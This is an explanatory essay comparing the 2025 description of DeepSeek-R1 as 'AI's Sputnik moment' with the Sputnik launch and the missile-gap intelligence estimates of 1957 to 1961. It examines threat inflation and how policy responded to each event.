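# DeepSeek-R1 as a "Sputnik moment" and the precedent of the missile gap

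## What "Sputnik moment" and "missile gap" mean

On Sunday 26 January 2025, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote on X, "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment." He was comparing a new Chinese AI model with the first artificial satellite, launched by the Soviet Union in 1957. Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, reported the comparison the next morning. A "Sputnik moment" is a rival's visible technical success that a country takes as proof that it is falling behind and must mobilize. Americans tend to remember the original fondly because it led to the Moon landings. But Sputnik also opened the years of the "missile gap", when the United States feared a Soviet lead in long-range missiles and armed against it, although the Soviets had no such lead.

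DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model, a program that learns to write text by training on an enormous amount of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. People call it a "reasoning" model because it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it gives an answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model learned to do this largely by trial and error. It attempted problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics, and the training strengthened whatever had led to correct answers. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) rated R1 "on par with OpenAI-o1", a reasoning model from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. R1 also looked cheap, which frightened investors. The American chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January, according to Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI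 Arms Race’ is Unhinged*.

Sputnik 1, a Soviet satellite, went into orbit on 4 October 1957. It weighed 184 pounds and did little besides send out radio beeps. The rocket that launched it was more worrying, because it belonged to the same family as the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that the Soviet Union had announced testing successfully that August. An ICBM can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. The State Department's *Sputnik, 1957* describes the resulting fear that the American military had fallen behind in new technology generally.

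The missile gap was a Soviet lead in ICBMs that many Americans mistakenly believed in from 1957 to 1961. A similar mistaken belief about long-range bombers, the "bomber gap", had come before it in the mid-1950s. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, traces the missile gap to a comparison of the ICBMs the United States planned to have with estimates of those the Soviet Union would have. The CIA helped write those estimates, and its *What was the Missile Gap?* calls them "reasonable, although erroneous". In 1961, photographs from American spy satellites and reports from a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, showed that very few Soviet ICBMs were in place. Bird and Bird conclude that the United States was ahead by then, and probably had been since 1959.

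From the start, much of the missile gap was a prediction. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, Kennedy (1958) warned of "the years of the gap" and placed the danger between 1960 and 1964.

### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who announces a Sputnik moment claims that a rival has achieved something, that the achievement shows a gap, and that the gap requires mobilization. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer made all three claims in a short speech, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*. He said DeepSeek had built a chatbot that ran more efficiently than American ones and cost much less to develop, which made it "all but official" that China was catching up. He concluded that Congress should legislate and invest.

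Schumer's wording was milder than the usual meaning of the phrase. Global Times' *More 'DeepSeek moments' ahead* (2026), from the Chinese state press, defines a Sputnik moment as suddenly realizing that one has fallen behind, whereas a country whose rival is catching up is still ahead. The achievements also differ in this way. No American rocket had put a satellite into orbit before Sputnik, but DeepSeek claimed only to have equalled an existing American model. Taken at face value, R1 was evidence that the American lead was shrinking.

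An achievement can be real even when there is no gap, and 1957 is a clear example. Sputnik orbited and the Soviet missile flew. Bird and Bird list the successful tests among the causes of the mistaken belief in a gap, alongside Soviet secrecy and boasting. The mistake was to infer a large force of rockets ready to fire from one working rocket. The missile was so unwieldy as a weapon that the Soviet Union deployed it at only one operational location. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Sputnik I*, people "equated space achievements with military and technological power".

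Drawing the same inference from R1 requires assuming that high scores in mathematics and programming contests represent Chinese AI as a whole. Guo and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, reporting that R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators and was not hugely better than DeepSeek's previous model at software engineering. Neither weakness shows how far apart the two countries were. Finding that out required measurements that could hardly have been made in the week of the alarm.

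A country can also be behind without needing to mobilize, because it may have other means of doing the same job or a remedy already under way. And mobilization can bring benefits even when there is no gap to close. *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (Rampell, 2025), a Free Press article that Andreessen's firm reposted, credits the American response to Sputnik with starting decades of dominance in science and engineering. If this is right, some of the spending on that response was worthwhile however few missiles the Soviet Union had.

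Separating these claims clarifies what people disagreed about in 2025 and after. According to Steidler's *China's DeepSeek AI Coup*, President Trump called R1 a "positive" and a "wakeup call for our industries", which amounts to a call to compete without admitting to being behind. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, agreed that R1 had caused an upheaval but thought the analogy revealed more about "American neuroses" than about DeepSeek. People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) celebrates a "pivotal technological leap" but rejects the Sputnik label as Cold War thinking. Looking back after a year, Siegler judged in *DeepSought* that the Sputnik moment had "sputtered", though he still thought it had been something of a wake-up call.

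### A rival's strength and what it would allow

People who raise an alarm can overstate how strong the rival is, what that strength would allow the rival to do, or both.

In January 1959 Phillips (1959), a retired brigadier general, asked in *The Growing Missile Gap* whether the Soviet Union would soon be able to attack "without fearing retaliation". For that, a lead in missiles would not have been enough, because the missiles would also have had to destroy nearly every American weapon that could strike back. According to Time's *The Coming Missile Gap*, Eisenhower's Defense Secretary, Thomas Gates, argued that even a Soviet lead of two or three to one in ICBMs in 1963 would not be a "deterrent gap", because the United States would still rely mainly on bombers carrying hydrogen bombs. The Soviet lead he expected never came. He and Phillips disagreed about how many bombers would survive a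 surprise attack, which nobody could work out from a count of Soviet missiles alone.

The same division applies to AI. "The best Chinese model is some months behind the best American one" is a testable claim about strength. Schumer's warning, "If America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere", is about what strength would bring. He may be right. AI has many more uses than a missile, and he most feared a Chinese lead in artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. But a benchmark score is not evidence for his warning, which needs a separate argument about how a lead in models turns into economic or military power.

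"Threat inflation" means presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. The term applies equally to an analyst who sincerely believes a bad estimate and a politician who knows it is wrong.

### Terms from 1957 and from 2025

Presidents received the official view of Soviet forces in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the agreed written judgments of the US intelligence agencies, with any dissents recorded. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes the modern procedure, in which an analyst writes a draft, senior officials from all the agencies negotiate over it, and an agency that disagrees can have its view put in the text or in a footnote. NIEs cover foreign developments and do not compare them with American forces, so Bird and Bird treat the 1950s estimates as only the Soviet side of the missile gap. Pessimism about American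 missiles also contributed to the perceived gap, since the public saw launch failures and knew less about how well several of the new missiles were progressing.

In December 1957 the agencies wrote that Soviet ICBM testing had an extremely high priority, "if indeed it is not presently on a 'crash' basis". A crash program is a project that gets exceptional funding and priority to save time, usually by running steps in parallel that would normally be done in sequence. For instance, builders might start on the launch sites before the missile has passed its tests, which saves months but risks expensive mistakes. Rampell uses the same term approvingly for the American response.

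A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Guo and colleagues claimed "frontier results" for R1 on reasoning tests, which is a narrower claim than being at the frontier in everything, and by late 2026 R1 was far from the frontier on any test. R1 is also an open-weight model, meaning that DeepSeek published its trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds), so anyone with suitable hardware can run and test it. Outsiders could therefore check DeepSeek's claims about performance, whereas no American in 1957 could inspect a Soviet missile. But outsiders could not learn from the parameters what the training had cost or what other models Chinese companies had yet to release.

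Export controls here are US rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia's H800, a chip with reduced specifications that Nvidia designed to sell in China under those rules. Liu and Widder found that American official texts treated R1 as a sign that the controls were leaking, while the Chinese state news agency presented it as proof that they had failed.

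### Four questions and a test of cause

The two episodes can be compared by asking the same questions about each: what people observed, what they inferred about the gap, what governments and companies then built or funded, and which limits changed.

The last question concerns restraints, meaning any limits accepted for safety or stability, such as a test, a custody rule for weapons, a spending ceiling, a regulation or an agreement with a rival. According to the State Department, talk of a treaty to ban nuclear testing faded for several years after Sputnik. But limits do not always change in the direction an alarm would suggest. Some time after R1, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chip in China, and Schumer attacked him for helping China in the race in *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump’s Reckless Decision To Allow Sales*.

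Many things that happened after Sputnik and after R1 would have happened anyway. To credit a surprise with a decision, one needs to know whether the decision came first and whether the people who made it cited the surprise.

Timing can rule out a cause. A document in the CIA reading room traces American research on long-range missile components, which led to the Atlas ICBM, back to 1946, so Sputnik cannot have started that work. It may have sped the work up, so each increase in money or priority needs its own date. Stargate, a $500 billion plan to expand American AI, is a similar case. Hetzner notes that the Trump administration unveiled it in the week before Andreessen's post, when R1 was barely out and the alarm had not begun. The timing fits better for Eisenhower's request on 8 October 1957, four days after Sputnik's launch, that his Defense Secretary have the Army ready a rocket for a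 satellite launch. NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone* counts this request among his steps against the Soviet propaganda victory.

By the CIA's own account, Sputnik stunned the public and the press but not the government's policy and intelligence staff. The agency had reported in June 1957 that a Soviet satellite launch was imminent. Officials who acted that October may have been reacting more to the public than to the satellite.

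Citing a surprise as the reason for a decision is weaker evidence of its influence than timing, because people can cite it to justify something they already wanted. Schumer (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told the Senate on 27 January that DeepSeek's announcement was "precisely why I made AI a top priority in the last Congress". That Congress had ended before R1 came out. He presumably meant that he had long feared something like it, but his remark shows how easily a politician can use a new event to justify an earlier choice. Liu and Widder describe a wider cycle in which people use claims about an "AI race" to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the spending and restrictions as proof of the race. About the strongest evidence available is a decision made after the surprise by people who cited it and had not been asking for the same thing beforehand.

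### Timeline, 1957 to 1963 and 2025 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August 1957 | The Soviet Union announces a successful ICBM test. |
| 4 October 1957 | Sputnik 1 goes into orbit; Sputnik 2 follows on 3 November. |
| December 1957 | US intelligence agencies suggest that the Soviet ICBM program may be on a "crash" basis. |
| 31 January 1958 | The United States launches its first satellite, Explorer. |
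| 14 August 1958 | Kennedy warns the Senate of "the years of the gap". |
| 5 February 1959 | The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claims that his country is mass-producing ICBMs. |
| 1959 | The United States deploys its first ICBM unit. |
| August 1960 | An American Corona satellite returns more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane. |
| November 1960 | Kennedy wins the presidency after a campaign in which the missile gap was an issue. |
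| September 1961 | A new NIE sharply lowers the estimate of Soviet ICBMs. |
| Spring 1963 | Kennedy asks his national security adviser for a study of how the missile-gap episode came about. |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1. |
| 26 January 2025 | Andreessen calls R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". |
| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia's shares plunge; Trump speaks of a "wakeup call" and Schumer repeats the Sputnik comparison. |
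| June 2026 | Global Times reports talk of "another DeepSeek moment" after a Chinese model ranks second in the world at coding. |
| July 2026 | The Chinese company Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3, and Americans again ask who is winning. |
| September and November 2026 | Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, meet in Washington and then in Shenzhen, with AI on the agenda. |

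## Sputnik, 1957 to 1958: what was known and how Washington reacted

### What the launch proved

When the Soviet Union announced its ICBM test in August 1957, the United States could not verify the claim because, according to David (2020) in *Starting to Crack a Hard Target*, American intelligence had nothing that could detect or track a launch from Tyuratam, the new Soviet test range in Kazakhstan. Analysts learned of the first test, on 21 August, from the Soviet news agency, and of a second, on 7 September, because Khrushchev mentioned it to a French politician.

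Sputnik removed most of the doubt, because its radio signal was easy to pick up from the ground. Its launcher was the R-7, the ICBM announced in August. Sputnik 2, launched on 3 November with a dog named Laika aboard, weighed about 1,120 pounds, six times as much as the first. Analysts calculated that an ICBM with the same propulsion could carry a 2,000-pound warhead 5,500 nautical miles. There was good reason that autumn to think more highly of Soviet rocketry than in March, when the intelligence agencies had thought the Soviets could probably have a prototype ICBM with a 1,500-pound payload ready for use in 1960 or 1961.

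But a satellite could demonstrate only range and thrust. A missile also has to bring its warhead down intact and near a target, whereas a satellite succeeds in almost any orbit. Sputnik 1 burned up when it fell back into the atmosphere in January 1958. *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter in Cornell University Press's *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024), adds that Soviet guidance systems lagged behind American ones and that Soviet nuclear warheads were still too big for the missile's nose cone. Even the rocket's great power was partly a sign of weakness, because Soviet engineers could not yet build small instruments or light alloys and so needed enormous thrust to lift anything useful. Eisenhower and his advisers did not know this in October 1957.

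The launch also did not show how many missiles the Soviet Union had. On 28 August an American U-2 spy plane had photographed Tyuratam, and the pictures showed one finished launch area and another probably under construction. Yet Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, declared that the Russians beyond a doubt had "the ultimate weapon". NASA's *One Small Ball in the Air* notes that the Soviet Union deployed only four R-7s as ICBMs. The Soviets withdrew them because they were too difficult to prepare for launch and very vulnerable to attack. The same rocket went on to fly more than 1,200 times as a space launcher.

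### What the government expected

The United States and the Soviet Union had both publicly promised to launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a research program that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley 2017), a history from the CIA's own journal, traces the US agencies' forecasts of a Soviet launch. In a December 1955 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agencies judged that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. A month later, the CIA's scientists thought late 1956 or early 1957 was possible if the Soviets spared no effort. By March 1957, the agencies had concluded in a new NIE that the Soviets could launch a satellite that year, and expected them to try hard to be first.

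The analysts were much less accurate about the date. The CIA report of June 1957 had "early launching" in its title but was hedged in the text, and a week later the agency's director, Allen Dulles, wrote to the Pentagon that the evidence did not support even a probability for the timing. In July the agency reported a Soviet scientist's remark that the launch would come in September or October. Another agency report, on 30 September, suggested that a launch was still some way off. Four days later, American officials learned of Sputnik from the Soviet announcement.

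Ryan and Keeley call this record a success, while the National Security Archive, introducing David's documents, counts Sputnik among the Soviet breakthroughs that American intelligence missed. Both verdicts can be right, because the agencies knew roughly what was coming but not when. CIA reviewers wrote in 1958 that the estimate of Soviet ability had proved right, "yet we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite." Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence for the agency, said, however, that she had the launch window by May 1957, could not get a colleague to circulate it, and won a case of champagne from him when Sputnik was launched. Ryan and Keeley found no report that precise from so early in the year.

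Eisenhower expected a Soviet satellite. His staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, recalled in 2000 that the president had called it "not anything I haven't been worrying about for three years or more." Goodpaster was speaking four decades later, but the documents support his account. Dulles had told the National Security Council in January 1957 that the Soviets could launch early that year.

Eisenhower had also accepted the risk of coming second. In 1955 his administration chose Vanguard, a new Navy rocket that could not be ready before 1958, over an Army proposal based on the existing Redstone missile. The administration wanted to keep the satellite from delaying military missiles and to share the results openly. It also wanted to establish that a satellite may pass over any country, a right that American spy satellites would later need. Earlier that year the National Security Council had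 noted that the first country to launch would gain considerable prestige, but Eisenhower gave this little weight.

The U.S. Army might well have orbited a satellite first. On 20 September 1956 it fired a rocket to an altitude of 682 miles, after warning the chief designer, Wernher von Braun, not to put a satellite in the nose cone. On 8 October 1957 the deputy defense secretary, Donald Quarles, told Eisenhower that a Redstone could have orbited a satellite a year or more earlier. The Soviet first was therefore weak evidence that the Americans had been unable to do the same. Quarles also saw a benefit in Sputnik, because no country had protested when it flew overhead, which helped to establish the right of overflight that Eisenhower wanted.

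### What Eisenhower could not say

On 9 October Eisenhower told 245 reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota." He also conceded that he wished the United States were further ahead in missiles and that the Soviets had probably gained a psychological advantage. The next day's coverage was unfavorable, and many people took his calm for complacency.

Eisenhower's best evidence on Soviet missiles was secret. U-2s had been flying over the Soviet Union since July 1956, at about 70,000 feet, and from their photographs he had concluded that the Soviet ICBM was still in early testing, with no preparations for deployment. Dulles urged him to tell the public that the United States could photograph the Soviet Union from the air. Eisenhower refused because exposure would have put the flights at risk. Publicizing them would also have been awkward, since they violated Soviet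 airspace and he admitted that he would treat Soviet flights over America as an act of war. He wrote to a friend that some of the things he could not mention "would do much to allay the fears of our own people."

The U-2 photographs showed a single finished launch area at Tyuratam, the main Soviet test range. This was good evidence that the Soviets could not fire a large force of ICBMs in autumn 1957, but much weaker evidence about 1959 or about places where no U-2 had been. Eisenhower approved flights sparingly. According to David, a plane photographed Tyuratam at an angle on 5 August 1957, another flew directly over it on 28 August, and none photographed it again until 1959. *Sputnik and the Race for Space* puts the Soviet lead in ICBM development at a few months at most, while consultants who reviewed the CIA's estimates after Sputnik told Dulles that the United States was two to three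 years behind in experience with ballistic missiles. Publishing the photographs would have helped Eisenhower with the public, but it would not have settled how many missiles the Soviets might build next.

### How alarmed the public was

For a long time historians wrote of a national panic. In *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, Launius wrote that only the word "hysteria" began to capture the mood, and compared the shock to Pearl Harbor. In *The Sputnik Challenge* (1993), Robert Divine praised Eisenhower for refusing extreme measures but faulted him for failing to convince Americans that all was well. Yanek Mieczkowski later argued in *Eisenhower's Sputnik Moment* that most Americans had not panicked, and that politicians and journalists had generated the crisis. Wang (2016) found this convincing in a review of the book, and quoted Mieczkowski's phrase "a press and political panic."

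Much of the evidence comes from polls that the social psychologist Donald Michael summarized a year after the launch in *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958). The table adds a Gallup result from the magazine *American Heritage* that suggests the opposite.

| Pollster | Result |
|---|---|
| Survey Research Center, six months before Sputnik | Half of Americans had never heard of an earth satellite. |
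| Gallup, in Washington and Chicago | 50% thought Sputnik a blow to American prestige. |
| Minneapolis Star and Tribune, in Minnesota | 65% thought the United States could launch a satellite within 30 days of the Soviet success. |
| Opinion Research Corporation | 13% thought the country dangerously behind, 36% behind but able to catch up, and 46% at least level. |
| Gallup, soon after Sputnik | Half of Americans thought the Soviets led in missiles and long-distance rockets. |

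Another survey, by Claude Robinson, found that 95% of Americans knew about Sputnik and that 40% had dismissed it without serious thought. About 80% believed that the United States was at least even with the Soviet Union or would soon catch up. This is so close to the Opinion Research figures that it may be the same poll. Eisenhower's approval in Gallup's polls fell from 79% in January 1957 to 57% in November. The struggling economy and his decision in September to send troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce school integration may have contributed. Robinson concluded that the president's popularity had dropped over the summer and that Sputnik had not lowered it further.

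These numbers support Mieczkowski, with some reservations. Several of the samples were local. People can also believe that a rival is ahead without being frightened, and half the country apparently did believe it. Robinson asked his questions in the days after Sputnik 1 and added more only after the first American satellite, so he missed the worst period in between. Launius himself came to place the public's alarm later, telling Space.com for its article *Sputnik Moments* that Americans' worry fully developed only after two further blows, which he compared to strikes in baseball.

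Sputnik 2 was one blow, and the American reaction to the first Sputnik may have helped bring it about. According to Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race*, the outcry in the American press convinced the Soviets to go ahead with it. The other blow was the failure of Vanguard. The White House invited the press to watch a test launch on 6 December 1957, hoping to restore confidence. The rocket rose about three feet and disintegrated in flames, and newspapers called it "Flopnik" and "Kaputnik." Eisenhower had already asked for an Army rocket as a backup, although the order reached the Army's engineers only on 8 November, after Sputnik 2. They put Explorer 1 into orbit on 31 January 1958. By the time Eisenhower left office, Wang notes, the United States had launched 31 satellites and the Soviet Union nine.

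Michael thought that any trauma was in Washington. Officials judged the public's mood by newspaper coverage, which was more excited than readers were. Eisenhower may have made this mistake too. On 7 November he told the National Security Council he had heard that day that fear "had pervaded the population."

Some of the people who spread the alarm also stood to gain from it. Scientists and defense companies saw a chance to get more government money. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, and Senator Stuart Symington were leading candidates for the 1960 Democratic presidential nomination. One of Johnson's aides recalled that Johnson began planning an investigation on the night of the launch. In January 1958 Johnson told fellow Democrats that whoever won the race for space would have "total control over the earth," though nothing about Sputnik, a sphere that sent out radio beeps, suggested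 this. He may have been sincere, since he later wrote of his "profound shock" that another country might overtake America in technology.

Less than two weeks after the launch, the United States Information Agency reviewed foreign opinion. Its report, *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957), found that American prestige had taken a severe blow and that near-hysteria in the United States was making friendly countries more worried.

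### New institutions and older plans

Admirers of the response to Sputnik usually cite its civilian measures in space exploration, science and education. Most of these were partly new and partly already in preparation.

The earliest of these changes came in Eisenhower's televised address of 7 November 1957. He announced the first presidential science adviser, James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He also moved an existing committee of scientists into the White House, where it became the President's Science Advisory Committee. At the committee's October meeting with Eisenhower, which it had arranged before Sputnik, one of its members, the physicist Isidor Rabi, had suggested appointing an adviser. The post gave scientists a direct line to the president, and Killian became one of his most trusted advisers.

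The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) followed on 7 February 1958. Neil McElroy, the defense secretary, put it in charge of all military space projects, partly to stop the armed services from competing over them. *ARPA is born*, published by the agency's present-day successor, DARPA, lists its first areas of research as space technology, missile defense and solid rocket fuel. The services had already budgeted for much of the work ARPA took over. Its budget fell from about half a billion dollars in fiscal 1959 to just over $200 million in fiscal 1961, because most of the space projects had gone to NASA or back to the services. DARPA credits the early agency with the TIROS weather satellite and with helping to found materials science as a field, through university laboratories it began funding in 1960. ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet grew, came about a decade after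 Sputnik.

The creation of NASA is the clearest case of Sputnik changing a decision. On 4 February 1958 Eisenhower told Republican leaders that he wanted to keep space work in the Defense Department. "I'd rather have a good Redstone than hit the moon," he said. That same day, with rival bills already before Congress, he asked his science advisers for a plan. They proposed a civilian agency, and within a month he had agreed. He signed the law on 29 July, and NASA opened on 1 October. Its core was the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a research body founded in 1915 that had been moving into space research during the 1950s. NASA (2023) gives a similar account of its origins, in which the crisis prompted a law that combined existing elements.

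The efforts that led to the National Defense Education Act began before Sputnik. Eisenhower's education secretary, Marion Folsom, recalled that the administration had already decided to shift its plans from building classrooms to teaching mathematics and science. The Senate had passed federal aid to education in three successive Congresses, but the House let it die, according to an account quoted by STS Infrastructures. Representative Carl Elliott was out of Washington holding education hearings when the satellite went up. In WHYY's *Why Sputnik’s signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*, a colleague remembers him saying, "This is our chance to do something." Stewart McClure, a Senate committee clerk, had the idea of presenting the bill as a defense measure, and the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center traces the act's name to his suggestion.

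On 27 January 1958, Eisenhower sent Congress an education program that would have cost $1.6 billion over four years. He proposed 10,000 scholarships a year, but the House replaced them with loans, which he did not mind. On 2 September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans, graduate fellowships, and school teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages.

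The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, was already growing fast before Sputnik. By its own figures, its budget was $16.0 million in fiscal 1956, $38.6 million in 1957, $49.5 million in 1958 and $132.9 million in 1959. The budget had therefore more than doubled by fiscal 1957, which ended in June, before Sputnik was launched. The jump in fiscal 1959, after Sputnik, was similar in proportion but more than three times as large in dollars. Mazuzan, in the agency's own history, *The National Science Foundation*, points out that the NSF had recommended federal money for university laboratories in June 1957, so Sputnik sped up a policy already proposed. By 1968 the budget was close to $500 million. Mazuzan attributes the later growth partly to the baby boom and President Johnson's social programs.

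The benefits that admirers credit to Sputnik are therefore largely real. Air Force Magazine (2007) describes a surge in engineering students and a turn toward mathematics and science in schools, and American Heritage links Sputnik, through NASA, to the Moon landing. Sputnik helped bring about at least some of these changes. After three failures in Congress, an education bill needed a push, and Sputnik supplied one. Mazuzan thinks the resulting act mattered most because it opened the way for later federal education laws.

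Congress passed the education bill even though it had also heard that the Soviet Union might not be ahead in missiles. FEE, a libertarian foundation critical of the act, recounts that McElroy and Quarles flatly denied in testimony that the Soviet missile program was ahead. The commissioner of education urged Congress to pass the bill for the sake of national security but acknowledged that the country was not in grave danger "as of this moment." A Senate committee reported that the United States was probably ahead in many scientific fields.

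## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961: how the figures were made, used and corrected

The belief in a missile gap grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American air attachés counted 28 of the new Soviet Bison bombers. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviets had about twice as many, and a 1956 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) allowed for 500 bombers able to reach the United States within four or five years. CIA economists then studied photographs of the planes and found tail numbers ending in 20 to 24 and in 30 to 34, but none ending in 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. Fred Kaplan tells this story in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), a history of American nuclear strategists from which Bird and Bird reprint a chapter. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* mentions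 a later view that the Soviets had staged the air show to deceive. By early 1960 the agencies expected the Soviets to have only 135 heavy bombers that summer.

Air Force analysts had expected 500 Soviet bombers partly because they assumed that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to destroy a long list of American targets, which would take about that many. When the bombers failed to appear, the analysts could have questioned this assumption, but after Sputnik they could keep it by supposing that the Soviets had switched to missiles. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence kept the figure of 500 and applied it to missiles instead.

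### From four launches to 500 missiles

By December 1957 American analysts knew of four large rockets launched from Tyuratam, two of which had carried the Sputniks. In the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), a special National Intelligence Estimate issued that month, the agencies admitted that the other two might have been rehearsals for the satellite launches. The Joint Staff's intelligence deputy thought that flight tests of a specific ICBM had not even begun. Yet the agencies brought forward their estimated date for the first usable Soviet ICBMs by about two years, from 1960 or 1961 to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957).

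Their calculation started with testing. At Kapustin Yar, an older test site for shorter-range missiles, the Soviets had fired at least 300 missiles since 1953, 22 of them in August 1957 alone, and very few had failed in flight. The analysts assumed an ICBM would need 20 to 50 test flights and that the Soviets could work up to three or four a month. At that rate, 20 flights take about half a year and 50 take a year or more, which fits the dates the analysts gave for the first ten missiles.

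The agencies had no direct evidence that the Soviets were preparing to build ICBMs in quantity, but Soviet industry had the skills and a planned economy could concentrate on the task. They assumed production would start at six or seven missiles a month and reach 40 a month after 10 to 14 months. They had no direct evidence of launch sites either, but reasoned that the Soviets had had enough time to build some. They also estimated that basing 500 missiles would cost $2.2 billion to $3.5 billion, depending on the method, with options ranging from trains to underground launch sites, and judged that the Soviets could afford any of them. They concluded that, after the first ten missiles, the Soviets could have 100 in about a year and 500 in two or at most three years.

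The figure of 500 was an assumption. The agencies wrote that they had chosen it arbitrarily and had no evidence that the Soviets planned such a force, so strictly speaking they were estimating what Soviet industry could do. But in their first conclusion they predicted that the Soviets would seek a "substantial" ICBM capability as rapidly as possible, and a footnote on the same page defined "substantial" as 500 missiles. Together these statements amount to a forecast. The agencies also circulated their conclusions separately from the full discussion. An official who saw only the conclusions would have learned that the definition was arbitrary, but not that the agencies had no evidence of a Soviet plan for 500 missiles.

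In their next estimate, in August 1958, the agencies moved the first ten missiles back to 1959 and kept the figure of 500 for 1961 or 1962. This time they warned in a footnote that the figures measured productive capacity and did not represent "an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles." The State Department's Office of the Historian published the text in *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*.

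### Why missing evidence did not lower the numbers

The Soviets tested ICBMs more slowly than expected. By August 1958 the CIA had counted six firings. The Hyland panel, a group of missile experts from industry and the armed forces whom the agency consulted, expected 30 to 40 by July 1959. When the panel met in August 1959, the total was 25. It concluded that the Soviet program was "deliberate" and that the earlier belief in a crash program had been wrong. Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, two CIA analysts, describe this change of view in an internal history from the early 1970s that Bird and Bird also print.

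The agencies accepted the panel's view but still expected a large force. In the NIE of February 1960, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, they forecast 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961. According to Parkinson and Potter, the low end of the agencies' forecasts corresponded to the output of one factory and the high end to the output of two. The agencies also calculated how many missiles the Soviets would need to destroy American bomber bases and other retaliatory forces, but warned that the answer depended heavily on guesses about how accurate Soviet missiles would become and how American forces would develop. A forecast made this way partly measures American weakness, because if exposed bases made 200 missiles worth having, the analysts supposed that the Soviets were building about that many.

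The agencies had some reason to expect deployment, because the missile worked. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* lists seven generally successful ICBM firings after early November 1959, two of them to a range of 6,500 nautical miles. Parkinson and Potter consider this continued testing the strongest evidence then available. It misled the agencies because they did not know Soviet leaders had decided to deploy very few missiles of that type.

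But nobody could find the missiles. In April 1960 a working group of the intelligence agencies finished reviewing about 95 suspected launch areas. It confirmed one, the Tyuratam test range itself, classed four others as possible and twelve as undetermined, and doubted or ruled out the rest. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, estimated from American experience that 500 missiles on the forecast schedule would take hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps half a million, and a workforce that large should have left traces.

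The usual explanation was that U-2s had not yet photographed large parts of the country. On 1 May 1960 Francis Gary Powers set out to photograph some of them, including Plesetsk and Yur'ya, two suspected ICBM sites where the Soviets were indeed installing missiles. The Soviets shot him down, and the overflights ended. In the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, an NIE of August 1960, the agencies conceded that they had too little direct evidence to establish the scale of the Soviet program, so they relied partly on indirect evidence and on general arguments about Soviet strategy. The Army's intelligence chief correctly objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation."

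In an unpublished briefing note of 14 February 1961, Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the NIEs, was confident about the Soviet missile's range, propulsion and guidance but called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but felt he had to because the ICBM was the one threat that the United States could not answer. The note survives in a file that became the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), along with a November 1968 review by Howard Stoertz, another CIA officer. Stoertz found that the numbers had stayed high because the estimators decided they could not take a lack of firm evidence of deployment to mean a lack of deployment.

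The rule made sense for regions that nobody had photographed. But a search that finds nothing is still evidence against a hypothesis, and the evidence is stronger if the search was likely to find something. If half a million people had been building launch sites, the Americans would probably have picked up some sign of it by 1960, even with incomplete photographs. Finding no sites should therefore have lowered the forecast for mid-1961 considerably. Stoertz found that the forecast was substantially unchanged by the presidential election in November 1960.

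From late 1958 the Soviets claimed to be mass-producing ICBMs, and Khrushchev later compared the output to sausages. The claim was a bluff, but papers that CIA analysts wrote in January and June 1959 accepted it as fact. The analysts had some reason to believe it. In December 1957 the intelligence agencies had noted that Soviet claims of this kind generally rested on real performance, and the claim of an ICBM test in August 1957 had turned out to be true.

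### How large the errors were

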